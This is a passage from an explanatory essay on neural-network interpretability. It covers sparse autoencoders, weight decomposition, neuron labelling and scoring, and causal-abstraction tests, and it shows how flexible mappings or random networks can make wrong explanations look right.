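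In the three-feature example, most of the stored pairs would lie along one of the three directions, so an autoencoder would have a good chance of finding those directions. It would still make the strengths slightly too low. If feature 1 is present alone and λ is 0.2, the quantity to minimise is (1 − f₁)² + 0.2f₁, which is smallest at f₁ = 0.9, so the copy is 10% too weak. Researchers have designed many variants of the autoencoder partly to reduce this shrinkage.

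The *reconstruction error* is whatever the copy misses, and it can be large. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) expressed it in terms of training compute. When one of the best autoencoders of that time replaced a language model's activations at a single layer with its copy, the model usually did no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Loss on an ordinary scale understates this damage, because an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that the conversion to compute is hard to do properly and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

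The entries can also change with the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one entry for cars where a larger one has separate entries for parked cars and racing cars, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In *absorption*, a general entry stops firing on cases that a more specific entry has taken over, so "car" might not fire on racing cars even though its label covers them. Leask and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes and found that a larger one has some entries for things that a smaller one missed and others that are finer versions of entries the smaller one already had. Because the researcher chooses the size, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that an autoencoder recovers a fixed list of the network's own features. A readable dictionary also doesn't prove much by itself, because autoencoders trained on random networks can produce one too.

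Autoencoders remain attractive where there are no neurons to use as units. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running total called the *residual stream*. The network doesn't apply an activation function, such as one that sets negative values to zero, to the individual numbers in this stream, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to mean something.

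### Splitting up the weights instead

An autoencoder's dictionary describes the numbers passing through a network, but the weights turn one set of numbers into the next. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this mismatch makes it hard to work out from a dictionary how to edit a model's weights, or how the model will behave on a different input distribution.

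Their method splits each grid of weights into a sum of *subcomponents*. A subcomponent reads its input x along one direction v and writes the result along another direction u, so it contributes u(v·x). There can be more subcomponents than the grid has rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition. Training pushes the subcomponents towards four properties. They should add up to the original weights, with a correction term for any remainder. On any one input, as few as possible should matter, and removing any combination of the rest should leave the output unchanged. Each should also be as simple as possible.

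The requirement about removal applies to every combination of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they would seem idle in a test that only removed all the supposedly unneeded parts together, but removing either one alone changes the number by 5. Nobody can test every combination, so an optimiser searches for the most damaging one, and training penalises the result. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call the method *adversarial parameter decomposition*. They expect the requirement to discourage splitting as well.

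Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They compared it with *transcoders*, relatives of the autoencoder that predict a layer's output from its input. The method needed fewer active parts for a given accuracy, and its parts were about as easy to interpret and split less. It also works on attention layers, which move information between words, and the researchers used it to find computations spread over several of the layer's standard divisions. As a demonstration, they rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emoticons. This goes further than most autoencoder studies, but the model is over a hundred times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, itself a small language model by current standards.

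The four properties don't always determine a single decomposition either, as the two-neuron edge classifier shows. Its first layer has weights of 1 and −1 into A, and −1 and 1 into B. One subcomponent can supply all four weights by reading L − R and writing it to A with a plus sign and to B with a minus sign. Two subcomponents, one for each neuron, also add up to these weights. If the left pixel is brighter, only A's subcomponent matters, because B outputs zero with or without its subcomponent. So under either decomposition, only one subcomponent matters for each picture with an edge. The first decomposition gives us one unit, "difference in brightness", and the second gives us two, "brighter on the left" and "brighter on the right".

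### Whether neurons were good units all along

The evidence against using neurons as the units includes measurements as well as odd examples. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than *principal components*, the directions along which activations vary most. Neurons in language models looked worse in two 2023 results that Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. When Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

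Some of the apparent advantage of autoencoders came from how people set up the comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, gave Llama 3.1 8B phrases such as "The parents", which should lead to "are" rather than "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' scores, kept the highest-ranked ones, and fixed the others at their average activation. Earlier work had used the outputs of a layer of neurons after another set of weights had mixed them. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better ranking method closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. About 200 neurons were then enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, as few as the number of autoencoder features required. This shows that neuron circuits can be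 small, but not that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron that matters for choosing the verb might do something unrelated in other sentences.

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, makes that stronger claim and withdraws some of the original evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. *Zoom In* also described a car feature that spreads into a set of dog neurons, as though the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata finds that no later neuron recovers the car feature from them. InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons, which Cammarata attributes to its design. In a version with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy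 to interpret.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining puzzles to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron develops new meanings from its existing ones during training. One neuron first responded to the letter pair "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think these meanings were unrelated, although each developed from the one before.

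For language models, Cammarata's main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that goes strongly positive for one thing and strongly negative for another counts as two clean poles. In the three-feature example above, three of the four poles have a single job even though three features share two neurons, so a high proportion of clean poles doesn't rule out superposition. Cammarata also warns that the figure depends on what one counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation must be before one ignores it.

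Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave firmer measurements of how much weak activations matter in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, and found that most neurons have one dominant role. They say that some neurons are polysemantic.

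All of these results came from one model, and the test left out a block that processes every token. In a pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons per token 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of non-mixture models, though only 1.4-fold in Granite. In the model that Tigges and colleagues used, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the omitted block is counted.

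This leaves the 90% figure untested, since a neuron can be one of many involved and still have a single function. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study. But the result matters for a complete explanation, because even with a perfect label on every neuron, accounting for one token in the largest Gemma model would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. A 2.9% rise in loss isn't obviously negligible either, for the reason Bushnaq gave about autoencoders.

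In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Many neurons take part when a model recalls a fact, but most represent concepts related to the fact. These findings are good evidence for using neurons as units. They are consistent with the older observation that many neurons fire on a confusing variety of inputs, because a neuron could fire for five unrelated reasons and contribute the same concept every time.

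Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both views could be partly right. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greatest, but not in the neurons, where interference at every step would create too much noise. One reason is that a weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, including Linsefors, found fewer live subcomponents in the neuron layers than neurons. If those layers stored many extra features in superposition, we would expect more subcomponents. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the model was very small.

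Other researchers think the excitement is premature. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, since labelling a neuron's strong activations is a small part of explaining what the network computes with them. Current evidence supports treating neurons as a sensible first choice of unit within their own layers, particularly when they fire strongly. There is much less evidence about weak activations, attention layers or the residual stream.

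### Writing a label and scoring it

Whichever units researchers choose, there are too many to label by hand. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had the language model GPT-4 label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. For each neuron, they collected passages that activated it strongly and showed them to GPT-4 with the activation marked at every token. GPT-4 proposed a short description. A second copy received only the description and some text, and guessed the activation at each token. The label's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Most labels scored poorly, and at the time the cause seemed to be the neurons themselves.

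A good score can also be misleading, depending on which tokens one checks. Imagine a neuron that fires on 1,000 tokens in a text of a million, with the label "names of months". The text contains 900 names of months, and the neuron fires on 600 of them. We can score the label in two ways:

precision = 600 / 900 ≈ 67%

recall = 600 / 1,000 = 60%

The label's precision is the proportion of months on which the neuron fires, and its recall is the proportion of the neuron's firings that are on months. The label is wrong about 400 tokens that aren't months but on which the neuron fires, perhaps days of the week, and about 300 months on which it doesn't fire, perhaps those in citation dates.

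Now suppose a researcher reads only the 100 strongest firings, and all of them are on months, so the label looks perfect. The other 900 firings include all 400 misses, and only 500 of them, or 56%, are on months. No list of firings would include the 300 months on which the neuron didn't fire.

Plain accuracy is even less informative. The label is wrong on 700 tokens in a million, so it is 99.93% accurate, but "never fires" would be 99.9% accurate. Researchers therefore often test a label on passages where the neuron fires and an equal number of random ones. If the first group comes from the strongest firings, our label again scores nearly 100%, because a random token has only about a 0.03% chance of being a month on which the neuron is silent. A harder test would deliberately include such months.

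Tigges and colleagues use AI agents to label neurons, which lets the labeller run experiments on a neuron instead of just reading a list of passages. From the resulting description, another model can predict whether the neuron will fire in a passage with 95% accuracy against random text. This is impressive, but random text is the easier comparison. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description, token by token. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired, but only where the neuron fires strongly. Models given the descriptions could also write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

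A neuron with several meanings may need several labels. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that splits a neuron's behaviour into separate patterns, writes an explanation for each, and revises it after seeing how the neuron responds. On three open language models, the resulting labels correlated better with real activations than labels written in a single pass. However, with enough labels one can describe any neuron, so the precision and recall of the whole set matter more than how neat each label looks.

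Cost limits how thoroughly researchers can check labels. Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000 neurons, so at ten cents a label, a full set would cost about $46,000 before any testing. Human ratings are harder to scale. Raters have usually judged only whether a label fits a neuron's strongest activations. Showing them random inputs instead would waste most of their time, since our months neuron fires on average once in 1,000 random tokens. Oikarinen and colleagues (2026) have raters judge whether a label fits a vision model's neuron across all inputs. They show raters the most informative inputs more often and then correct for the uneven selection, which costs much less than choosing inputs at random.

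### What makes a unit fire and what its firing does

A label such as "names of months" describes when a neuron fires, but not what effect it then has. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a transformer neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. However varied the inputs that activate it, the neuron can only add or subtract some amount of that vector.

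One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would get very different labels depending on whether we described its inputs or its effect. It pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone labelling it by its inputs would call it polysemantic, even though its effect is the same in both cases, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. The neuron has this effect through negative activations, so it adds the opposite of its fixed vector, and someone who read the vector without checking the sign would get the label backwards.

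Cammarata describes a similar mistake about a neuron that responds to references to the Titanic. An automated tool reported that the neuron also had some unrelated functions, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding words.

Explaining the two-neuron network from earlier also requires both kinds of label. Neuron B fires on the same pictures whether the network outputs A + B or A − B, so its firing label is the same in both versions. Its effect label is "raises the output" in the first version and "lowers the output" in the second, which is the difference that the dictionary of firing labels couldn't explain. Effect labels are harder to write for a large model because a vector's effect on the output depends on every later layer that uses it.

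Each kind of label has its own practical test. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons whose labels related to harmful text and used their activations as detectors. These did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered a model's behaviour by adding neurons' output vectors to it, which worked about as well as trained methods. These results are roughly what one would expect if a neuron's effects are more coherent than the inputs that make it fire.

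## Testing a mapping and ruling out one that the researcher has invented

Researchers can label a unit by observing when it fires, but observation alone can't show whether later parts of the network use the unit for what the label describes. A unit could track the sum of two numbers perfectly even if no later part used it. To find out, a researcher can change the unit's activation and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

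### Swapping activations between two inputs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that adds three digits, a + b + c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b, holds S in one unit, and then adds c. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a *source* input, (4, 5, 6), and saves the unit's activation, then runs it on a *base* input, (1, 2, 3), but replaces the unit's activation with the saved one. This swap is called an *interchange intervention*. If the hypothesis is right, S is now 4 + 5 = 9 while c is still 3, so the output should be 12 instead of 6.

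An output of 12 would be encouraging but not conclusive. Each source digit is 3 more than the corresponding base digit, so a unit holding b + c or a + c would also give 12. A source of (4, 7, 9) would distinguish these possibilities.

| What the unit holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |
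| a + b, but nothing uses it | 6 | 6 |

With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million pairs of base and source. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. A unit that holds a + b and passes it on scores 100%. If the unit holds b + c instead, the prediction is right only when a − c is the same in both inputs, which happens in 6.7% of pairs. An unused copy of a + b also scores 6.7%, because swapping it doesn't change the output, so the prediction is right only when both inputs have the same a + b.

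Wrong hypotheses score this badly only because the network has 28 possible outputs. When the answer is just "true" or "false", a wrong mapping can score about 50% by chance.

Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of negations and phrases like "not every". A model built on the language model BERT got 88% right, and an older type of network got 46%. Using swaps, they found that the BERT model partly followed a tree-shaped logical procedure for combining the phrases, but they found no such structure in the older network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses swaps to train a network rather than study it, so that its internal causes match a chosen algorithm.

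### The condition for causal abstraction

Researchers can see all of a network's weights, so in one sense they already know every cause in it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines when a simpler algorithm is a faithful account of those causes.

Their mapping assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, with no overlap, and puts neurons that correspond to nothing in a leftover group. For each group, a rule turns the activations into a value of the variable. Together these rules form a function τ from states of the network N to states of the algorithm H. They also determine a function ω, which turns an intervention on the network (fixing some activations) into an intervention on the algorithm (fixing some variables). The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if, for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

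τ(N under i) = H under ω(i)

On the left, we intervene on the network and then map the result. On the right, we map the intervention and then run the algorithm. In the addition example, i puts the unit's activation from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), and mapping the resulting state gives S = 9 and an output of 12. On the right, ω(i) sets S to 9 in the algorithm, which adds c = 3 and also gets 12. The condition covers every variable in the algorithm, whereas interchange intervention accuracy compares only the outputs.

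Even a small hypothesis takes many runs to check completely. Geiger and colleagues describe a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and checks whether the two results agree. Three shapes in four positions give 81 possible inputs. Each test that swaps both intermediate results uses one base input and two source inputs, so there are 81³ = 531,441 combinations. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm, and the algorithm passed every test. For a large model, researchers can only test a sample.

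A trained network may hold the two results along directions instead of in separate neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes *distributed alignment search*, in which a researcher rotates a layer's coordinates, swaps values along the new axes, and rotates back. Gradient descent finds the rotation for which the swaps best match the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues report that this recovered the shape-comparing algorithm in a trained network where it was not apparent from the weights. But the search optimizes the mapping for the same kind of test that is then used as evidence for it, so a good score might reflect how extensively the researcher searched.

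*Causal scrubbing*, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, replaces activations in ways that should not change the output if the hypothesis is right. If the unit matters only through a + b, we can replace its activation on (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (0, 3, 8), because both sums are 3, and the output should stay at 6. A unit the network doesn't use would also pass this test, so the researcher also replaces activations in the rest of the network, using inputs that need to match the original only in what the hypothesis says those parts carry. Parts that supposedly carry only c might get their activations from (9, 9, 3). If they actually carry a + b as well, the output changes to 21. The score is how much of the network's performance remains after all the replacements. Scrubbing is therefore better at detecting what the explanation left out, while an interchange intervention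 tests a specific prediction about what a unit does.

### Many explanations of one small network

A mapping can pass every swap without being the only one that does. Take a network that decides whether exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1 (a function called XOR). Its neurons are

A = max(0, a + b)  and  B = max(0, a + b − 1),

and it answers "yes" if A − 2B is above 0.5.

| Inputs a, b | A | B | A − 2B |
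|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that A detects "at least one", B detects "both", and the output is "at least one but not both". Another is that A already contains the answer and the output copies it. In this second explanation, an activation of 1 in A means "exactly one" and any other activation means "not exactly one". Both explanations fit every row of the table.

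A swap can distinguish the two explanations. If the base is (1, 0) and we replace A with its activation on (1, 1), then A is 2 and B is 0, so the network answers "yes". The first explanation predicts this, because A still means "at least one" and B still means "not both". The second predicts "no". The first explanation correctly predicts the network's answer for every possible swap.

But the second explanation also scores 100% if we treat A and B together as one unit that means "exactly one", because swapping both neurons at once always makes the network give the source's answer. This is a coarser description of the same network and, like the one-line program for the edge classifier, we can't use it to predict what happens if a neuron breaks. The finer description lets us work out that without B the network will wrongly answer "yes" to (1, 1).

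In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a trained XOR network met their criteria. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that every gate's value followed from those before it. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

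These readings only had to be consistent with ordinary runs, as both explanations of neuron A were. Swaps are a harder test, but they didn't narrow the readings to one either. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR that could fit in a network of that depth and tried only two of them. They found 159 mappings that passed every swap, including some for each formula. These counts exclude trivial variants, such as exchanging the names 0 and 1.

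Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings that passed every swap rose from 8 to 3,700. Under 2% of the networks had exactly one such mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

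Exhaustive counting is impossible for larger networks, but Méloux and colleagues examined the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that performed their part of the task perfectly.

They count two explanations as conflicting if the explanations use different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. This definition is strict, and some of the conflicts might not matter. They found that choosing the smallest circuit could not single out one explanation. It would also be odd to reject a completely different algorithm because it used one extra neuron. They draw a comparison to classical mechanics, where two formulations start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Competing explanations of a network may likewise be equally good for prediction and control but disagree about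 what the network represents.

### A mapping flexible enough to fit anything

The mappings so far have used neurons or rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the mapping to be arbitrarily complex, provided it is reversible and works on one layer at a time. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs that task, at least for interventions built from activations that real inputs produce.

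The assumptions are fairly mild:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with text or digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- From any layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

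Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. They concede that the third can fail in theory, though it seems to hold in practice.

The addition network shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose the network computes b + c first, but a researcher claims that it computes a + b first. No two inputs produce the same activations, so the mapping can recover the input, say (1, 2, 3), from a layer's activations. It can then compute 1 + 2, write the result, 3, in a slot called S, and record the input in the remaining slots.

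To perform the swap, the researcher writes "9" in the slot for S and runs the mapping backwards to get activations for the network. No real input produces "S = 9" together with a record of (1, 2, 3), so the mapping can turn this combination into any activations that no other combination uses, including ones from which the network outputs 12. With an entry like this for every combination, the mapping scores 100% even though the network never adds a and b. The mapping does all the arithmetic, as did the overlong rule for spotting diamonds that worked like a human simulator.

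This proves only that such a mapping exists, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. Their experiments suggest that training can also find one. They used a small network that compares two pairs of objects, as in the task with shapes, and tried three kinds of mapping: single neurons, rotations, and a reversible neural network. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer. That drop had looked like evidence about where the small network keeps the two comparisons, but accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer when the mapping was a reversible network.

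The most complex mapping still reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network, which had only its random starting weights. Because the answer is true or false, this is well above chance but less extreme than it sounds.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from Pythia, an open family, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second half of the sentence names the two people in the same order as the first half. Only the two largest sizes learned the task. Yet flexible mappings matched the algorithm to models of every size, and matched it perfectly to models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

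The theorem assumes that the network performs the task, so it doesn't apply to these untrained models. The mapping must have supplied some of the ability. A perfect score with a mapping this flexible is therefore no evidence that a language model uses the algorithm.

### Readable labels for untrained networks

Labels for the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary have a similar weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. A language model labelled 100 entries per autoencoder. To score a label, they gave a language model passages with certain words marked and asked which marks showed where the entry actually fires.

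In many settings, trained and randomised models scored about the same. The randomised models did worse at the smallest sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The control was a trained model given random numbers in place of each word, with new numbers every time the word appeared. It scored close to chance, so the test could detect a complete absence of structure.

Many of the labels for the randomised models were probably true. These models' entries tended to fire on one particular word or a few words, and a network with random weights can keep words apart without having learned anything about them. Text already has structure, since most words are absent from most sentences, and Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve this structure or even add to it. A label like "fires on the word 'however'" can therefore be correct even if training did not produce the behaviour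 it describes.

A different measurement did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. Entries from later layers of trained models fired on a wider variety of words than those from earlier layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things, whereas entries in randomised models fired on a narrow range of words at every layer. A researcher who looked only at the scores would therefore have missed a real difference in what the entries represent.

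### Choosing meanings to make the sentences true

Logicians know a general version of this problem. A dictionary, in their sense, assigns a thing to each name and a set of things to each description. The sentence "the diamond is inside" is true under a dictionary if the thing assigned to "diamond" belongs to the set assigned to "inside".

Suppose a predictor represents a diamond inside the vault and an egg outside it. A person who has seen a misleading video believes that the egg is inside and the diamond is outside. Under the intended dictionary, both beliefs are false. But a dictionary that maps "diamond" to the predictor's representation of the egg, and "egg" to its representation of the diamond, makes both true.

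We can nearly always do this, given enough material. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true of some collection of things. If a network has enough distinct states, we can use those states as the things and assign the words to them so that the sentences are true. In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a related argument to question whether the truth of a theory can determine what its words refer to.

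Training a reporter on a person's answers is in effect a search for a dictionary that makes those answers true. When the person is mistaken, the search will favour a scrambled dictionary over the intended one. More answers make it harder to find a scrambled dictionary that fits, while a larger predictor makes it easier. Speakers of either language can correct an ordinary translator, but here speakers of only one can make corrections. Even requiring the reporter to always be truthful wouldn't help, because it could predict what a person would say and then choose meanings that make it true.

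Interventions rule out some scrambled dictionaries. If changing the state that supposedly represents the diamond moves the egg in the predicted video, the dictionary is wrong. But the theorem by Sutter and colleagues also applies to interventions, so interventions don't solve the problem unless we also limit the mapping.

The intended meaning can also be unclear when nobody is mistaken. In a small example from the discussion that followed the SmartVault report, the predictor has a variable for each video frame that records whether the diamond is gone in that frame, and another for whether the diamond was stolen at any time. In the training videos, a stolen diamond never comes back, so "stolen at any time" always has the same value as "gone in the last frame".

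A reporter could use either variable to answer "was the diamond stolen?" and get every training question right. The answers differ only if a thief takes the diamond and returns it before the video ends. The camera works, the labels are correct and both variables belong to the predictor, so checking for tampering or for a human simulator would find neither.

An intervention could reveal the difference. We could set the variable for an early frame to "gone", hold the variable for the last frame at "present", and see which answer the reporter gives. However, someone has to think of a case where the diamond is taken and then returned before they know to try this.

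### Ruling out invented mappings and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to restrict the mapping. A rotation can't use the trick in the proof because it can't contain a separate entry for every input. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the best linear mapping improved roughly in step with the model's own performance, which began to rise around training step 3,000. When the mapping was an eight-layer reversible network, it was nearly perfect at every step, including the start. The linear result therefore looks far more like a measurement of the model. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the mappings themselves may supply some of the ability.

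With this restriction, researchers could miss concepts that the network represents in some other way. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week around a circle, and numbers along a helix. Capturing a position on a circle requires two directions rather than one. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues preferred not to build linearity into their theory. If researchers allow more complicated mappings only when simple ones fail, they have to decide how much the score must improve to justify the added complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do that.

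A linear mapping can also pass every swap and still be wrong about the mechanism. This happens when the swap works by switching on a pathway that is normally inactive, which researchers have called an "interpretability illusion". For example, suppose x is either 1 or −1, and a network outputs w + 2v, where neuron w always equals x and neuron v is 0 on every ordinary input. A third neuron, u, also equals x, but nothing uses it.

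A researcher now tests the direction halfway between u and v, which is (0.71, 0.71). On a base input with x = −1, the pair (u, v) is (−1, 0), and on a source input with x = 1, it is (1, 0). When the researcher replaces the base's component along this direction with the source's, (−1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The output goes from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1, as it would if the direction carried x. The opposite swap works too, so the mapping scores 100%, even though w alone determines the output on ordinary inputs.

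One could catch this by noticing that v is never 1 in normal use. Méloux and colleagues report that defenders of distributed alignment search replied to such examples partly by pointing out that the explanation still lets people predict and control the model. This is a fair defence if control is the goal, but the explanation would still mislead anyone who wants to know how the network normally computes its answer.

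Running the same procedure on an untrained network takes less work than most of these checks, and Heap and colleagues recommend doing so routinely. If a method gives a perfect score on random weights, we can't learn anything about training from a perfect score on a trained model. But a mapping that does better on the trained model can still be the wrong one. The choice of control also matters. Heap and colleagues got results closer to the trained model's when their random weights matched the average and spread of the trained ones than when they used the model's actual starting weights. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, flexible mappings fitted the small Pythia models less well after training than before, so an untrained model's score isn't always the lower limit.

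Researchers can also test the mapping on interventions that they didn't use to fit it. The flexible mappings did well on new sentences of the same kind. But when Sutter and colleagues fitted the mapping on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, accuracy was low, which suggests that the mapping had memorised facts about particular names. New names are therefore a much better test than new sentences. But the researcher has to know which kind of novelty matters. Holding back a random tenth of the vault videos would not expose the last-frame reporter, because none of the videos shows a returned diamond. A failure on new names is also ambiguous, since the network might compute the right variable even if this mapping doesn't capture it.

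In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare families of networks so that they don't have to choose a single mapping. They regard two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to its own variant's than to the other network's. If both networks use the same algorithm, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time. The score is 1 when the two families are indistinguishable and 0 when each network is always closer to its own variant.

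They first tested this method on networks whose procedures they already knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, turned each into a transformer, and generated 100 variants of each. Four procedures sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Networks with the same procedure had high scores. Networks with different sorting procedures scored 0.43 with one another on average, but only 0.01 with the counting networks, so the method picked up the broad similarity among the sorting procedures as well as the differences.

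They also compared models on sentences like the one about Juana and the mango. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this result holds more widely, a researcher could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that is indistinguishable from it on the test.

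This is a better check than a high score on one network, mainly because of the trial with known answers. However, it can show that two networks share an algorithm without showing what the algorithm is. Researchers also have to find the circuit first, to know which components they can safely change. Méloux and colleagues found that a network may have many circuits that work equally well. The comparison also reintroduces an assumption about linearity, because it measures how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into another's.

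The remaining option is to follow a concept through training from the point where the network first learns it. People settle what some words mean partly by their history. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned the name from earlier ones. Similarly, someone who had watched the neuron since it first responded to "iy" would understand why it later responded to "do it yourself".

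The Pythia results suggest that tracking a network through training could help expose an invented mapping. A mapping that captures an algorithm should start to work at about the stage when the network learns that algorithm. The linear mapping roughly did so, while the most flexible one worked before the model had learned anything. Tracking would still take a lot of work, because researchers would need saved copies of the model from throughout training and would have to interpret each one. A network might also reorganise what it represents so abruptly that they lose track of a concept. And in the vault example, if "gone in the last frame" and "stolen at some time" had emerged together and agreed in every training video, their history wouldn't show which of them a reporter had learned to use.

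## Measuring how much of the behaviour an explanation accounts for

A label can be correct and still leave a network's accuracy unexplained. For example, one small transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Researchers who look inside find that it attends more to larger numbers, meaning that it gives them more weight when it combines the four, and that it copies whatever it attends to. Both labels are correct, but we can't tell from them how often the model gets the answer right.

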